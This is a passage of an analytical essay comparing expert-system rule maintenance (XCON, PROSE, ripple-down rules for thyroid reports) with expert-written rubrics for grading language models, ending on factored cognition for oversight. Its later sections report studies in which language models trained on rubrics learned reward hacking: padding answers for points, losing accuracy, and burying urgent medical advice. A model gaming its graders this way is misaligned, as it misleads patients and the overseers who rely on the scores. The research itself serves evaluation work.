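Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and rewriting XCON in it. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes part of this work, based on a 1988 account by Bachant. The product knowledge had become too complex for any one person to maintain, so the project developed ways of dividing the rules into modules, which let maintainers specialise in part of the product range. The modules made explicit which rules belonged together, so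 a specialist would not have to understand all the others.

In 1987, Soloway and colleagues assessed RIME's potential to make maintenance easier. Digital was still writing the new version, so the researchers had no maintenance record to compare with XCON's, and their case for lower upkeep was a forecast. A direct test would have been to give maintainers of both versions the same product changes, then compare how long the changes took and how many new errors they caused.

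Wright and colleagues were themselves building a configurator, PROSE, for AT&T's telephone equipment. They had XCON's maintenance problems in mind and chose to separate facts about products from the procedure for using them. PROSE stores its product knowledge as descriptions of equipment and the limits it must satisfy. One kind of shelf, for example, has seven slots, which line packs and monitoring packs share. PROSE states this as

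line packs ≤ 7 − monitoring packs.

An order with two monitoring packs can therefore have at most five line packs. The limit holds whatever else the program has already decided, so no one needs to know when it will apply. A separate program searches for an arrangement that satisfies all the limits. For a cross-connect system, which routes signals between telephone lines, it first tries to meet the customer's needs with one cabinet, then two, and so on.

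In a system like this, one rule would require a fan for any module in the top slot, and another would require a regulator for any adaptor. An adaptor in the top slot would need both, and adding one requirement would not cancel the other.

PROSE also checks its descriptions for contradictions when it loads them. This check would catch two incompatible statements about a shelf but could miss a mistake that is consistent with everything else. For example, if someone typed 8 instead of 7 in the formula, two monitoring packs would appear to leave room for six line packs. Product experts at AT&T also typically attended code inspections and often corrected misunderstandings. Wright and colleagues say experts could easily follow the descriptions with a little help.

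Customers sometimes sent AT&T a list of equipment they had chosen themselves. A clerk could type in the list without needing to be able to design the system, and PROSE would check whether the configuration was valid, using the same knowledge it used to produce one. PROSE could check a list this way because the conditions for a valid configuration were definite and available separately from any procedure for finding one.

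The evidence that PROSE was cheaper to maintain is limited. Wright and colleagues include lower operating costs and faster updates among the benefits they expected, but give no measurements. They do report that sweeping changes to the first product required editing only the product knowledge, and that the pricing, engineering and customer-service programs could then all use the new version. But PROSE had processed its first order in 1990, so its knowledge base had had little time to become tangled. The knowledge base for the first product was also only 15% of the code.

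### Changing products and badly divided rules

A high rate of change does not by itself mean that Digital had divided the job badly, because someone had to tell the program about each new disk drive Digital sold, however good the rules were. Wright and colleagues say that some AT&T products changed almost as fast as XCON's, at rates approaching 40% to 50% a year. If so, a different representation did not remove the need for frequent changes, but it could reduce the work and risk of each one.

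R1 grew from 250 to 750 rules in 1979, mainly to add missing knowledge. The rewrite cut the total to 500 by removing complications in the program itself. Of the roughly 350 rules added later in 1980, about 100 filled gaps, and the other 250 met new demands from factories, customers and sales offices. New hardware was not the main reason for any of these changes, although R1 also began to configure a second VAX model that year.

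The 50% figure from 1987 is a total, so it does not show how many changes came from new products, new requests, or repairs to earlier changes. Each cause would call for a different response. Earlier notice, which Wright and colleagues recommend, would help with new products, and better-separated rules would reduce repairs. Until someone updates the rules, an overseer who checks steps against them will approve wrong answers, whatever made the update necessary.

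### Whether XCON was typical

XCON was unusually large and had a dedicated staff. *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years* (Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen, 2002) cites a study of 130 expert systems at the chemical company DuPont, most of them very small and built by one person. A small system has fewer interactions between rules, but it may depend entirely on the person who wrote it.

Gill's telephone survey is the best evidence on what happened to early commercial systems in general. About a third of the systems in it were still thriving after five years. Nurminen and colleagues say the surveyed systems were initially reported as successes. Systems that never worked, or that nobody at the company remembered, were less likely to be included, so the survival rate for all expert systems was probably lower.

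Gill concluded that many systems were short-lived mainly for managerial reasons, not because they failed technically or economically. Users did not accept the system, the company could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities shifted. This counts against the idea that most early expert systems disappeared because their rules gave bad advice.

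Gill's findings are weaker evidence that the rules were easy to maintain. Losing a developer matters much more if nobody else can understand the rules, as the Hubble system's new maintainer might have found. Refusing to pay for maintenance is a managerial decision, but the cost depends partly on how the rules interact. Two of Gill's four managerial factors, keeping developers and moving to maintenance, could therefore result from the problem Digital had with XCON.

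Several of these causes appear separately in the Nokia systems that Nurminen and colleagues helped develop. They chose eight systems that they considered successful, so we cannot tell from these cases how common each cause was. Nokia used one of them, DXCON, to configure telephone exchanges for several hundred deliveries, and stopped around 1997 because its fixed-exchange business had become less important. A system for designing cables stayed mostly in experimental use until 1996. Its rules could not produce a wide enough variety of cables, and users found it clumsy to correct the results by hand. Engineers easily built a prototype of a radio-circuit design system from experienced designers' rules, but then had trouble keeping the rules up to date.

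The eighth system, MATIAS, analysed applications for farm loans at a Finnish bank. Most of its knowledge was already in documents about loan policies and regulations, so the builders did not depend on experts to recall it. They still needed a few thousand rules to encode it, and found them hard to check and maintain.

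## Garvan thyroid reports: experts correcting rules one case at a time

GARVAN-ES1 interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney. It had about a tenth as many rules as XCON, and its subject changed far more slowly than Digital's products, but it also became hard to maintain. Its maintainers decided that they had misunderstood experts' explanations. They developed ripple-down rules, a method that lets an expert correct the program one patient at a time without knowing how the other rules work.

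### A comment on every thyroid test

The thyroid gland produces hormones, chiefly thyroxine and T3, that affect how fast the body uses energy. The pituitary gland produces another hormone, TSH, which stimulates the thyroid. Thyroid tests give a family doctor several numbers that can be hard to make sense of together, so GARVAN-ES1 added a short comment interpreting them. Gaines and Compton say in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases* that the system had been in routine use since 1984 and produced about 6,000 interpretations a year.

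*Thyroid Hormone Rules* (1989) is probably a late version of the program, since this file of rules uses the same descriptors and diagnosis codes. Its rules first put each measurement into a category; a TSH between 0.2 and 6, for example, is normal. They also search the doctor's note for words such as "goitre", and allow for several misspellings of "thyroxine". Further rules then look for patterns. If the thyroid hormones are low but TSH is not high, the usual comment is that the results fit the "sick euthyroid state", in which another illness disturbs the tests of a patient with a healthy thyroid.

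### Five years of repairs

GARVAN-ES1 grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses while it was in use. By then, its maintainers could add only about two rules a day.

The 1989 file shows why. One rule diagnoses the sick euthyroid state in sick patients whose T3 is not low. It has six exceptions, including patients who take thyroxine or have had thyroid surgery. The corresponding rule for patients with low T3 has only one exception, for screening tests, and the file does not explain the difference. A sick patient with low T3 who has had thyroid surgery therefore matches both this second rule and a separate rule that attributes the results to the surgery. Someone has written "possibly wrong see ken" next to the surgery rule, and at least four other rules have the same note.

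Another rule includes a condition that no patient can meet, because it requires the same measurement to be both missing and normal. Whoever wrote the rule evidently meant to name a different measurement the second time. Another rule happens to cover the same patients, so the mistake is harmless, but a maintainer could discover that only by comparing the two rules.

### Why experts' reasons depend on the context

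Compton and Jansen examined these maintenance problems and concluded that experts never report how they reach a decision, but instead justify why it is correct. The justification varies with the context in which someone asks for it. It is accurate and adequate in that context, but causes problems when a knowledge engineer writes it down as a general rule.

Suppose a physician diagnoses an underactive thyroid in a patient with low thyroxine and high TSH. The physician will point to the high TSH if a colleague suspects the sick euthyroid state, and to the low thyroxine if the colleague thinks the thyroid is normal. Both answers are good, but the rule "high TSH means an underactive thyroid" would also apply to patients whose TSH and thyroxine are both high, a pattern that has other causes, such as drug interference, according to the 1989 file.

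This would explain why McDermott's experts named many exceptions only after they saw R1's mistakes, because each strange diagram gave them an alternative to argue against.

"Never" is too strong, though. Compton and Jansen drew their conclusion from maintenance work, in which experts are asked to defend a diagnosis they have already stated. That request invites a justification, however the expert reached the diagnosis. People who think aloud while they work, as Ericsson and Simon recommended, may give a better account of their reasoning. It is more plausible that the reasons experts give for a correction depend on what they are correcting, and ripple-down rules depend only on this weaker claim.

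### How a correction works

A ripple-down rule base starts with a default conclusion, such as "no thyroid disorder", and grows as follows:

1. The program checks a patient's results against the rules and gives the conclusion of the last rule that applied.
2. If the expert disagrees, the expert enters the correct conclusion.
3. The program shows this patient next to a stored case, the patient who prompted someone to write the faulty rule, and lists the differences between them.
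4. The expert chooses one or more of the differences as the conditions of a new rule.
5. The program attaches the new rule to the faulty one as an exception and stores the new patient with it.

Nobody edits or deletes the faulty rule. The exception can only affect patients who would otherwise have received the faulty rule's conclusion.

Gaines and Compton illustrate the method with real patients, including these three women. FTI is an estimate of how much thyroxine is available to the body.

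| | Case 2 | Case 25 | Case 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T3 | Low | Low | Low |
| FTI | Low | Low | Low |
| TSH | Normal | High | Slightly high |
| Recorded as sick | Yes | No | Yes |
| Of childbearing age | No | Yes | No |
| Correct diagnosis | 32 | 11 | 15 |

Diagnosis 32 is the sick euthyroid state. Diagnosis 11 is presumably an underactive thyroid, since low thyroid hormones with a high TSH are its classic sign.

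Case 2 leads to a rule that low T3 and low FTI mean diagnosis 32. Case 25 also has low T3 and low FTI, so the program gives her diagnosis 32, which is wrong. The expert compares her with case 2 and chooses the high TSH as the difference that matters. The program then gives case 41 diagnosis 11, because her TSH is high too. This is also wrong, so the expert compares her with case 25 and chooses the fact that she is sick. The rules now read:

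- IF T3 is low AND FTI is low, THEN diagnosis 32.
  - EXCEPT IF TSH is high, THEN diagnosis 11.
    - EXCEPT IF the patient is sick, THEN diagnosis 15.

The patient in case 2 is also sick, but her TSH is normal, so the program never reaches the last line and she still gets diagnosis 32. On its own, that line would give every sick patient diagnosis 15.

The rule still depends heavily on which difference the expert chooses. Case 41 also differs from case 25 in having a slightly high TSH, which in the 1989 file means between 6 and 10. If the expert had chosen that difference instead, the rule would have fitted all three patients equally well. But a sick patient with a TSH of 50 would get diagnosis 15 under the rule about sickness and diagnosis 11 under the rule about slightly high TSH. The expert has to use knowledge from outside the three cases to decide which is right. The expert may also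 not realise what a descriptor includes. For example, the 1989 file records everyone over 70 as sick.

When two patients look identical in the program's data but need different diagnoses, the expert can add a descriptor that distinguishes them. A program that learns rules from a fixed set of descriptors, as in the soybean experiment, cannot add one.

When Compton's group rebuilt GARVAN-ES1 in this way, they replaced the 650 rules with about 550 simpler ones and added rules at ten an hour, up from about two a day. Part of that increase may have come from already knowing the system's diagnoses.

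The faster rate also doesn't prove that Compton and Jansen were right about experts, because ripple-down rules limit the effects of each correction, which would help even if experts reported their reasoning perfectly. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* pointed out that an experiment was needed to test whether such tools solve the problem of context. Such an experiment could keep the nested exceptions but have some experts write them without seeing the stored case. If their rules were just as good, comparing patients would not be what makes the method work.

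### PEIRS and its commercial successors

PEIRS, which added comments to a wider range of chemical pathology reports, was the first ripple-down system in routine use, from about 1990. Kang, Preston and Compton report in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules* that it grew from about 200 rules to about 1,800. An expert added all the rules without help from a programmer or knowledge engineer. The project needed an engineer only at the start, to set up the data.

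*Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) describes LabWizard, a commercial successor from the Australian company Pacific Knowledge Systems. Fourteen laboratories had used it to build about 100 rule bases, which had processed an estimated 30 million reports. Adding a rule took about a minute of an expert's time, even in rule bases with thousands of rules. At that speed, the 1,600 rules that PEIRS gained in use would have taken about 27 hours, roughly half the time that PUFF's expert took for 55 rules. The one-minute figure presumably excludes the time that goes into reading reports and spotting errors, but pathologists already read reports as part of their job.

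This is the best evidence in the record that upkeep need not become harder as a rule base grows, as it did with XCON.

Evidence about accuracy is weaker. Beamtree (2023), which sells the software as RippleDown, says that 12 laboratories processed 7.5 million reports between April and September 2011 and sent out 85.4% of them without a pathologist's check. PUFF's physiologist read every report and accepted a similar share unchanged. Beamtree's figure measures how much the laboratories trusted their rules, not how often the rules were right. It also conflicts with Richards's description, in which both a human expert and a machine review a report before a doctor receives it.

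The software does include a safeguard. According to Pacific Knowledge Systems' *RippleDown Knowledge Builder Guide v8.0* (2017), an expert reviews every report that is the first of its kind, and can then choose to release identical ones automatically. How well this works depends on what "identical" means. If it means that the comments have the same wording, an unusual patient's report that wrongly contains a familiar comment would go out without review.

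### Repetition and the order of cases

Because each correction applies in only one place, an expert may have to enter the same knowledge several times. For example, if an expert adds an exception for lithium, a drug that can affect the thyroid, to a rule about low T3, the exception does not apply to patients whose T3 is normal. If doctors later learn something new about lithium, someone has to correct every branch that mentions it. Ripple-down rules are therefore better suited to filling gaps than to keeping up with a subject that changes throughout, as XCON's did.

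PEIRS also caused repetition because it could reach only one conclusion per report. A pathologist who wanted to comment on two unrelated problems had to write a combined conclusion. Ten possible comments on one group of tests and ten on another could require 100 combined conclusions. The builders of PEIRS limited the problem by choosing groups of tests where it seldom arose. A later version of the method follows every branch that applies and can give several conclusions, but the same wrong conclusion can then come from several branches, each needing its own correction. Richards reports that commercial programs can copy a correction to the other branches automatically.

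Kang and colleagues measured some of these effects by replacing the human expert with a program that had learned to diagnose from a complete set of cases. They started with an empty rule base and presented cases from the Garvan data in nine random orders. The rule base gained new rules whenever its conclusion differed from the simulated expert's. They kept the last quarter of the cases for testing and repeated the experiment on data from chess and tic-tac-toe.

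The order of the cases affected the error rate, and seemed to matter more for the original method than for the later version with several conclusions. In the later version, the simulated expert had to compare a new Garvan patient with about two to seven stored ones, on average, to write a sufficiently precise rule, which is more work than a single comparison but still manageable. In earlier simulations, rule bases built one correction at a time were about twice as large as those an algorithm produced from all the cases together.

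### Errors that nobody notices

Errors on new cases fell as the rule base grew, but they remained well above the errors on cases the system had already processed. Because 77.3% of the Garvan patients needed no diagnosis, even an empty rule base that always gave the default conclusion would have been wrong only 22.7% of the time.

More surprisingly, the growing rule bases made errors on some old cases that they had previously diagnosed correctly. In the original method, the expert compares the new patient with only one stored case, although the same rule may have correctly diagnosed many other patients. In the example above, suppose the program had earlier correctly given diagnosis 11 to a sick patient with a TSH of 50. It would not have stored her case, because she didn't need a new rule. The exception for case 41 would now change her diagnosis to 15, and the expert would not notice the error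 by comparing case 41 with case 25.

A new rule can also be too narrow. In another of Gaines and Compton's cases, the patient had low T3 and low FTI, no TSH measurement, and a doctor's note that mentioned an underactive thyroid. The program gave diagnosis 32, and the expert corrected it with a rule that also required the patient to be sick. But the patient in case 2, the stored case, was sick too, so this condition didn't distinguish the two patients. With only the rules in the example, a similar patient with no recorded illness would still get diagnosis 32, which attributes the results to an illness.

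A pathologist who reads this report can fix the rule in about a minute, but someone has to notice the mistake first. Like TEIRESIAS, the method starts from a conclusion that an expert already knows is wrong. Kang and colleagues' simulated expert checked every case and never missed a disagreement, so their results leave out the errors a busy pathologist would overlook. Ripple-down rules make it much easier for experts to say what is wrong with a conclusion, but don't divide up the work of judging whether it is wrong.

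Researchers therefore tried to make the programs flag their own doubtful conclusions, an aim set out in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*. In one approach that Richards describes, the program records which values of each descriptor have occurred with each conclusion. If a new patient has a value outside that record, the program warns the pathologist that the conclusion may be wrong.

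If case 41 were the only patient so far with diagnosis 15, this check would flag the sick patient with a TSH of 50, because case 41's TSH was only slightly high. It would also flag a sick 30-year-old woman with the same test results as case 41, because case 41 was not of childbearing age. The researchers found they needed to add filters to make the program ignore some descriptors in some circumstances. To write such a filter, someone has to know whether a woman's age matters to diagnosis 15.

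## Expert-written rubrics for grading language models

The Garvan pathologists could correct a rule only after noticing a wrong report. Developers of language models have the same problem on a larger scale, because their models write far more answers than specialists could read. Many developers therefore ask specialists to list in advance what a good answer should contain, and have a second model check each answer against the list. This list, called a rubric, consists of separate criteria, which are usually weighted.

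Like a rule base, a rubric is a decomposition of expert judgment, and ideally each of its criteria is a checkable subtask.

### HealthBench: physicians' criteria for medical conversations

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models respond in conversations about health. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, report that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, developed by 262 physicians across 60 countries. Most of the conversations are synthetic, and together they mention 674 diseases.

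Many criteria apply to only one conversation. Physicians also apply 34 consensus criteria across many conversations. One is whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. A criterion has positive points if it describes something desirable and negative points if it describes a fault. The model GPT-4.1 decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula for turning these decisions into a score:

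score = total points of the criteria the answer meets ÷ total positive points available.

A negative result counts as zero. Suppose a parent writes that a six-week-old baby has a fever, and the rubric, which is invented here, has four criteria:

- Tells the parent to have a doctor examine the baby today (5 points).
- Explains how to take the baby's temperature accurately (3 points).
- Lists signs that mean the parent should call an ambulance (2 points).
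- Recommends aspirin, which is dangerous for children (−4 points).

| Answer | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor today, ambulance signs | 5 + 2 | 70% |
| Doctor today, ambulance signs, aspirin | 5 + 2 − 4 | 30% |
| Doctor today, ambulance signs, ten times the safe dose of paracetamol | 5 + 2 | 70% |
| Doctor today | 5 | 50% |
| Temperature, ambulance signs | 3 + 2 | 50% |

The overdose could kill the baby, but it doesn't change the score because no criterion mentions doses. All four of the grader's decisions are correct, so the failure is in the rubric's coverage.

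The rubric also combines its criteria badly. The advice to see a doctor matters most here, but an answer that omits it can score the same 50% by covering the two easier points.

### PaperBench: 8,316 requirements for replicating research

PaperBench, another OpenAI test (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), gives a model a machine-learning paper and requires it to write code that reproduces the results. The test uses 20 papers from a 2024 conference. For each paper, two research engineers drafted a rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors corrected and approved it. Each rubric and its notes took many tens of hours to produce.

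The rubric is a tree. The top item requires the model to have replicated the paper, and the items below it are the paper's main contributions, each divided into smaller requirements. The writers kept dividing until an expert could check each item in under 15 minutes. They weighted each item by hand according to its importance relative to the others on the same branch. A grader marks each of the 8,316 items at the ends of the branches as pass or fail, and each branch's score is the weighted average of the items below it.

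By the paper's count, 3,674 of these items check whether the code looks right, 4,076 check whether it ran, and only 566 (7%) check whether the results match. Starace and colleagues point out that replication means matching the results, and that they included the other items to give credit for partial progress. But when they graded one model, o1, on the code items alone, its scores correlated only weakly (0.48) with its scores on the full test.

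The best model tested in April 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. That score is out of date, but Starace and colleagues' findings about writing rubrics are still useful. They found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the same quality, and the models of the time could not reliably write one from start to finish. They also acknowledge that many other rubrics for the same papers would be equally valid.

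### How far graders agree

OpenAI had physicians check a large sample of HealthBench grades. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In them, 186 physicians decided whether answers met the consensus criteria, and they passed 77% of what they graded. Pairs of physicians disagreed about 22% of the time, compared with about 35% if they had passed answers at random at the same rate.

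The physicians therefore got about 38% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The same calculation gives about 18% for the specialists who judged whole prescriptions in MYCIN's meningitis study. Smaller questions may have helped the physicians agree, but the comparison is rough because some HealthBench criteria are much easier to meet than others, which inflates agreement.

A comparison with today's judgments of whole answers is less encouraging. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of research reports without any criteria and agreed 71.4% of the time on which was better. Chance would give 50%, so their agreement was about 43% of the way from chance to perfect.

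Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in physicians' leniency explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Most of the rest depended on the particular case. Physicians disagreed more often when a conversation lacked information or was ambiguous, but not when medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Better-written criteria would probably reduce disagreement only slightly.

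On HealthBench's medical criteria, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. It scored 0.709 on F1, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect. On PaperBench, the model o3-mini reached an F1 of 0.83 against human grades, at about $66 a paper. Starace and colleagues estimate that an expert would need 12 hours to do the same grading, which would cost $1,200 at $100 an hour.

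Criteria that require professional knowledge are harder for non-experts and language models to grade. *Rubricon* (2026) reports a test on 367 criteria from ProfBench, a set of tasks in fields such as finance and physics. People without the relevant expertise agreed with the experts' grades 64.0% of the time, and GPT-5 mini agreed 72.5% of the time. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also reports that model graders matched human grades less well on expert questions than on general ones.

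The ProfBench result is the most worrying here for oversight, because the non-experts had the criteria in front of them and still often got the grade wrong. Splitting a judgment into short questions had not let outsiders check them reliably. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, on health care in Rwanda, attributes the gap between human and model graders mainly to people's use of clinical knowledge that isn't in the rubric.

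### Rubric scores against overall verdicts

Even if graders agree on every criterion, the total score can be a poor measure of quality. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JudgmentBench* on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and others reviewed it. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 produce excellent, good and intermediate versions for each task by telling it what level of qualities such as depth and precision to aim for. Fifty-one lawyers then scored versions with the rubric on some tasks and chose the better of two versions on others.

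| Result | Scoring with the rubric | Choosing the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| How often the version meant to be better came out ahead (chance is 50%) | 54.2% | 66.9% |
| Correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgments | 0.150 | 0.908 |
| Median time per evaluation | 4.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

The rubrics barely detected the intended differences. In about three-quarters of comparisons on a single criterion, the better and worse versions received the same number of points.

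But the lawyers' overall verdicts may not have been much better informed. The version meant to be excellent was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore had the model rewrite weaker versions to be longer than the excellent ones, and asked lawyers to judge 300 pairs again. The excellent version's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If being longer raises its win rate as much as being shorter lowers it, the excellent version would win about 57% of the time at equal length, not far above the rubric's 54.2%.

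Some of the longer rewrites may have been better, so 57% could be too low. The study is good evidence that these rubrics missed most of the difference between the versions, but much weaker evidence that experienced lawyers noticed that difference.

An answer that anyone can verify is a better standard than an opinion. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compares rubric scores with checks of the final result, in tasks about how cells and molecules are arranged in tissue. Among the tenth of attempts with the highest rubric scores, 34.2% passed the check, an unusually high share for these tasks. But in the middle of the range, a higher rubric score did not reliably mean a better chance of passing. Among attempts that did equally well on the check, rubric scores also differed between models, so some models apparently earned points for style.

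Rubrics did better at grading essays. In *iRULER* (2026), two experienced writing tutors agreed closely with each other, and a model's total scores matched theirs better with a rubric (0.88, where 1 is perfect) than without one (0.76). The tutors also scored each criterion separately, so the improvement partly reflects the tutors and the model grading the same things. It may also have helped that teachers have had a long time to work out what to look for in an essay.

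### Finding the missing criteria

*Rubricon* also reports that HealthBench's human-written answers do not score highly on the benchmark's expert-written rubrics. The people who wrote the answers may have left out things that matter, as surgeons do when they describe a procedure, or the rubrics may require more than a good answer needs. The scores cannot distinguish between these explanations because they only measure how much of a rubric each answer covers.

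None of these studies directly tests how well physicians can articulate their criteria, which would require comparing the criteria a physician first writes with the longer list that careful questioning produces. Several groups have made the easier comparison between expert-written and model-written rubrics. *RubricRAG* (2026) scored answers to HealthBench questions with both and found that the two sets of scores correlated at 0.331 to 0.545, depending on how the model produced its rubric. A model-written rubric would therefore often rank answers quite differently from a physician's.

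Part of the difference is in how specific each criterion is. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) found that other programs for writing financial rubrics named most of the expert's criteria but left out the correct values. For example, a criterion might require an answer to give a company's profit margin without specifying the correct figure. A grader who doesn't know the figure can only confirm that the answer contains a number. Colonoscopy checklists have a similar gap when they tell a surgeon to decide how hard to push.

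Experts' rubrics can also be flawed. *FinAutoRubric* notes that the expert rubrics for one set of financial questions list many facts that the questions do not ask for. A model that answered only what was asked would lose points for omitting them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that grading with a poor rubric can be worse than grading without one.

### Training models to score well

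Developers also use rubrics to train models. The model writes several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This tests a rubric much more severely than ordinary grading does, because training reinforces whatever earns points, even when it doesn't improve the answer.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the grader from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and science questions, and had three stronger models recheck the grades. When a weak grader scored the medical answers, the share of newly earned points that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The most common mistake was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

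With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, but gaps in the rubric remained. The three stronger models chose the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but chose the untrained model's on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85) and much less concise (−2.91).

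The rubrics encouraged this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, and about 9% depended on whether the content was true or on avoiding something undesirable. Listing what a good answer should include is easier than listing every way it could go wrong. HealthBench is less lopsided, at 76% and 22.5%.

The preference for the untrained model is probably exaggerated. The judges without the rubric still had instructions to score conciseness and accuracy, among other qualities, and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. This is reasonable advice, but it favours the untrained model's shorter answers.

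*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* has a stronger test, because it measures the damage with physician-written criteria that were not used in training. The researchers trained another small model, Qwen3-4B, on medical rubrics, then scored its answers on two sets of HealthBench criteria.

| Model | Criteria specific to each conversation | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
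| After training on added points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| After training on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on added points improved the model on the criteria specific to each conversation, which developers usually report, but its score on the consensus criteria fell by more than half. When someone wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both consensus criteria, one of which required that advice to see a doctor not be buried in the text.

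Both studies took their medical training rubrics from RubricHub, a collection that Mahmoud and colleagues describe as automatically generated, so the medical results are indirect evidence about training on experts' criteria. But physicians wrote the conversation-specific criteria, and the model that had become worse at giving the most important advice still improved its score on them.

Training on rubrics also had benefits. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two models judging without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing. A slightly larger model trained on science rubrics improved from 42.9% to 49.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained on rubrics followed instructions better than models trained on overall preferences.

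In medicine, the same two judging models preferred the untrained model in 65.7% and 93.6% of pairs. In science, one preferred it in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. Because judging models can disagree this much, a single model's overall verdict is a poor check on a rubric.

Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, also found that some aspects of quality fell as total rubric scores rose. They recover missing criteria by looking for qualities that count toward overall preferences but not toward the rubric score. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to leave out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model cannot learn to satisfy one fixed list. This makes a rubric harder to exploit, but it cannot supply a criterion that nobody wrote, such as a warning about overdoses.

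### The problem with adding points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage to adding up points. The researchers altered the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the average score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore gain points by dropping its most important recommendation and naming one more relevant item.

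Their remedy is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if an answer satisfies every criterion in it. In the fever example, one group might require the answer to recommend seeing a doctor today and not to recommend aspirin, for 5 + 4 = 9 points. The other might require the temperature advice and the ambulance signs, for 3 + 2 = 5 points. An answer that only recommends a doctor now scores 9/14 (64%), and one that covers everything except the doctor scores 5/14 (36%). Under the old formula, both scored 50%.

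Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss on the consensus criteria. This is good evidence that correct criteria can give a bad total, as critics of MYCIN's certainty factors argued. But asking the grader for one overall score based on the same list recovered nearly 40% of the loss, so careful grouping may have little advantage over letting the grader weigh the criteria itself.

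The full method also adds a failure clause to each group, which cancels the group's credit for a failure such as a delay in urgent care. A clause about harmful advice could catch the paracetamol overdose, but the grader would then have to recognise anything that might harm a baby, which requires much more medical knowledge than checking for the word "aspirin".

Letting the grader combine the criteria has its own drawback. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines rubrics that list criteria without saying what to do when they conflict. For a question about how to get to a campus, for example, one answer gives two routes with prices and another gives a single short recommendation, so each does better on different criteria. The study found that simpler model graders chose whichever answer met more criteria, although the rubrics did not give that rule. A more capable grader still left out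 the reasons for its trade-offs. An overseer could therefore read every criterion and grade and still not know why one answer won.

### Keeping rubrics up to date

Researchers have measured coverage and combination in some detail, but none of these studies counts how many criteria go out of date each year, as Digital's researchers did for XCON's rules. PaperBench should need little maintenance, because a published paper does not change, but medical advice does, and Liu and Liu recommend a system for continually updating HealthBench. Mahmoud and colleagues note that a fixed rubric also becomes stale as a model changes during training, and develops faults that its writers had not seen.

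Rubrics have one advantage over XCON's rules, which is that criteria don't trigger one another, so a physician can edit one without stopping another from applying. But the edit can still change how much the others count. If new guidance led a physician to delete the 3-point criterion about taking the baby's temperature, the score for an answer that met only the 2-point criterion about ambulance signs would rise from 20% to 29%, even though the answer was the same.

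## Whether the precedent holds when language models do the subtasks

Rubrics split up the grading of a finished answer, while factored cognition also splits up the work of reaching one. The non-profit research group Ought (2018) set out to learn whether people can answer a difficult question together when each handles a small piece without knowing the big picture.

In Ought's scheme, a person has perhaps 15 minutes to work on a question, and can answer it, make notes or ask sub-questions. Each sub-question goes to someone else, who sees only what it contains and can ask further sub-questions. The answers go back to whoever asked. Ought hoped that models would eventually learn to do this work, so that any harmful conclusion would have to pass through steps that people had endorsed. Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a later introduction to the idea, calls it a prerequisite for making a language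 model's reasoning explicit enough to supervise more easily.

The group acknowledged that it was trying to succeed where older, hand-written AI had failed. The main advantage it claimed was that a tree of questions could be enormous, because a trained model would learn to imitate the tree's answers without working through it. That might have helped INTERNIST-1, whose builders dropped the mechanisms of disease partly because the program could not search them quickly enough, but it would not have helped MYCIN's physicians explain why their rules were true.

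Ought also knew of problems that might be hard to split into subtasks. Someone who reaches an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook has built up concepts by solving easier exercises, and it isn't clear how to pass those concepts on to strangers who each have 15 minutes.

### What Ought's experiments found

One early experiment split problems by time. Volunteer programmers took ten-minute turns on mathematical puzzles and left notes and code for the next person. A single programmer would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each puzzle. They started 40 puzzles, and at least 25 were still unsolved after five turns. Handing over work evidently slowed the programmers down, as Ought had expected.

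According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), the group switched in March 2019 from splitting tasks to splitting the evaluation of experts' work, which is closer to what an overseer of AI does. Ought (2020) describes one such experiment in detail:

1. An expert read a film review and wrote a claim about it that the expert considered at least 90% likely to be true, or at least 90% likely to be false.
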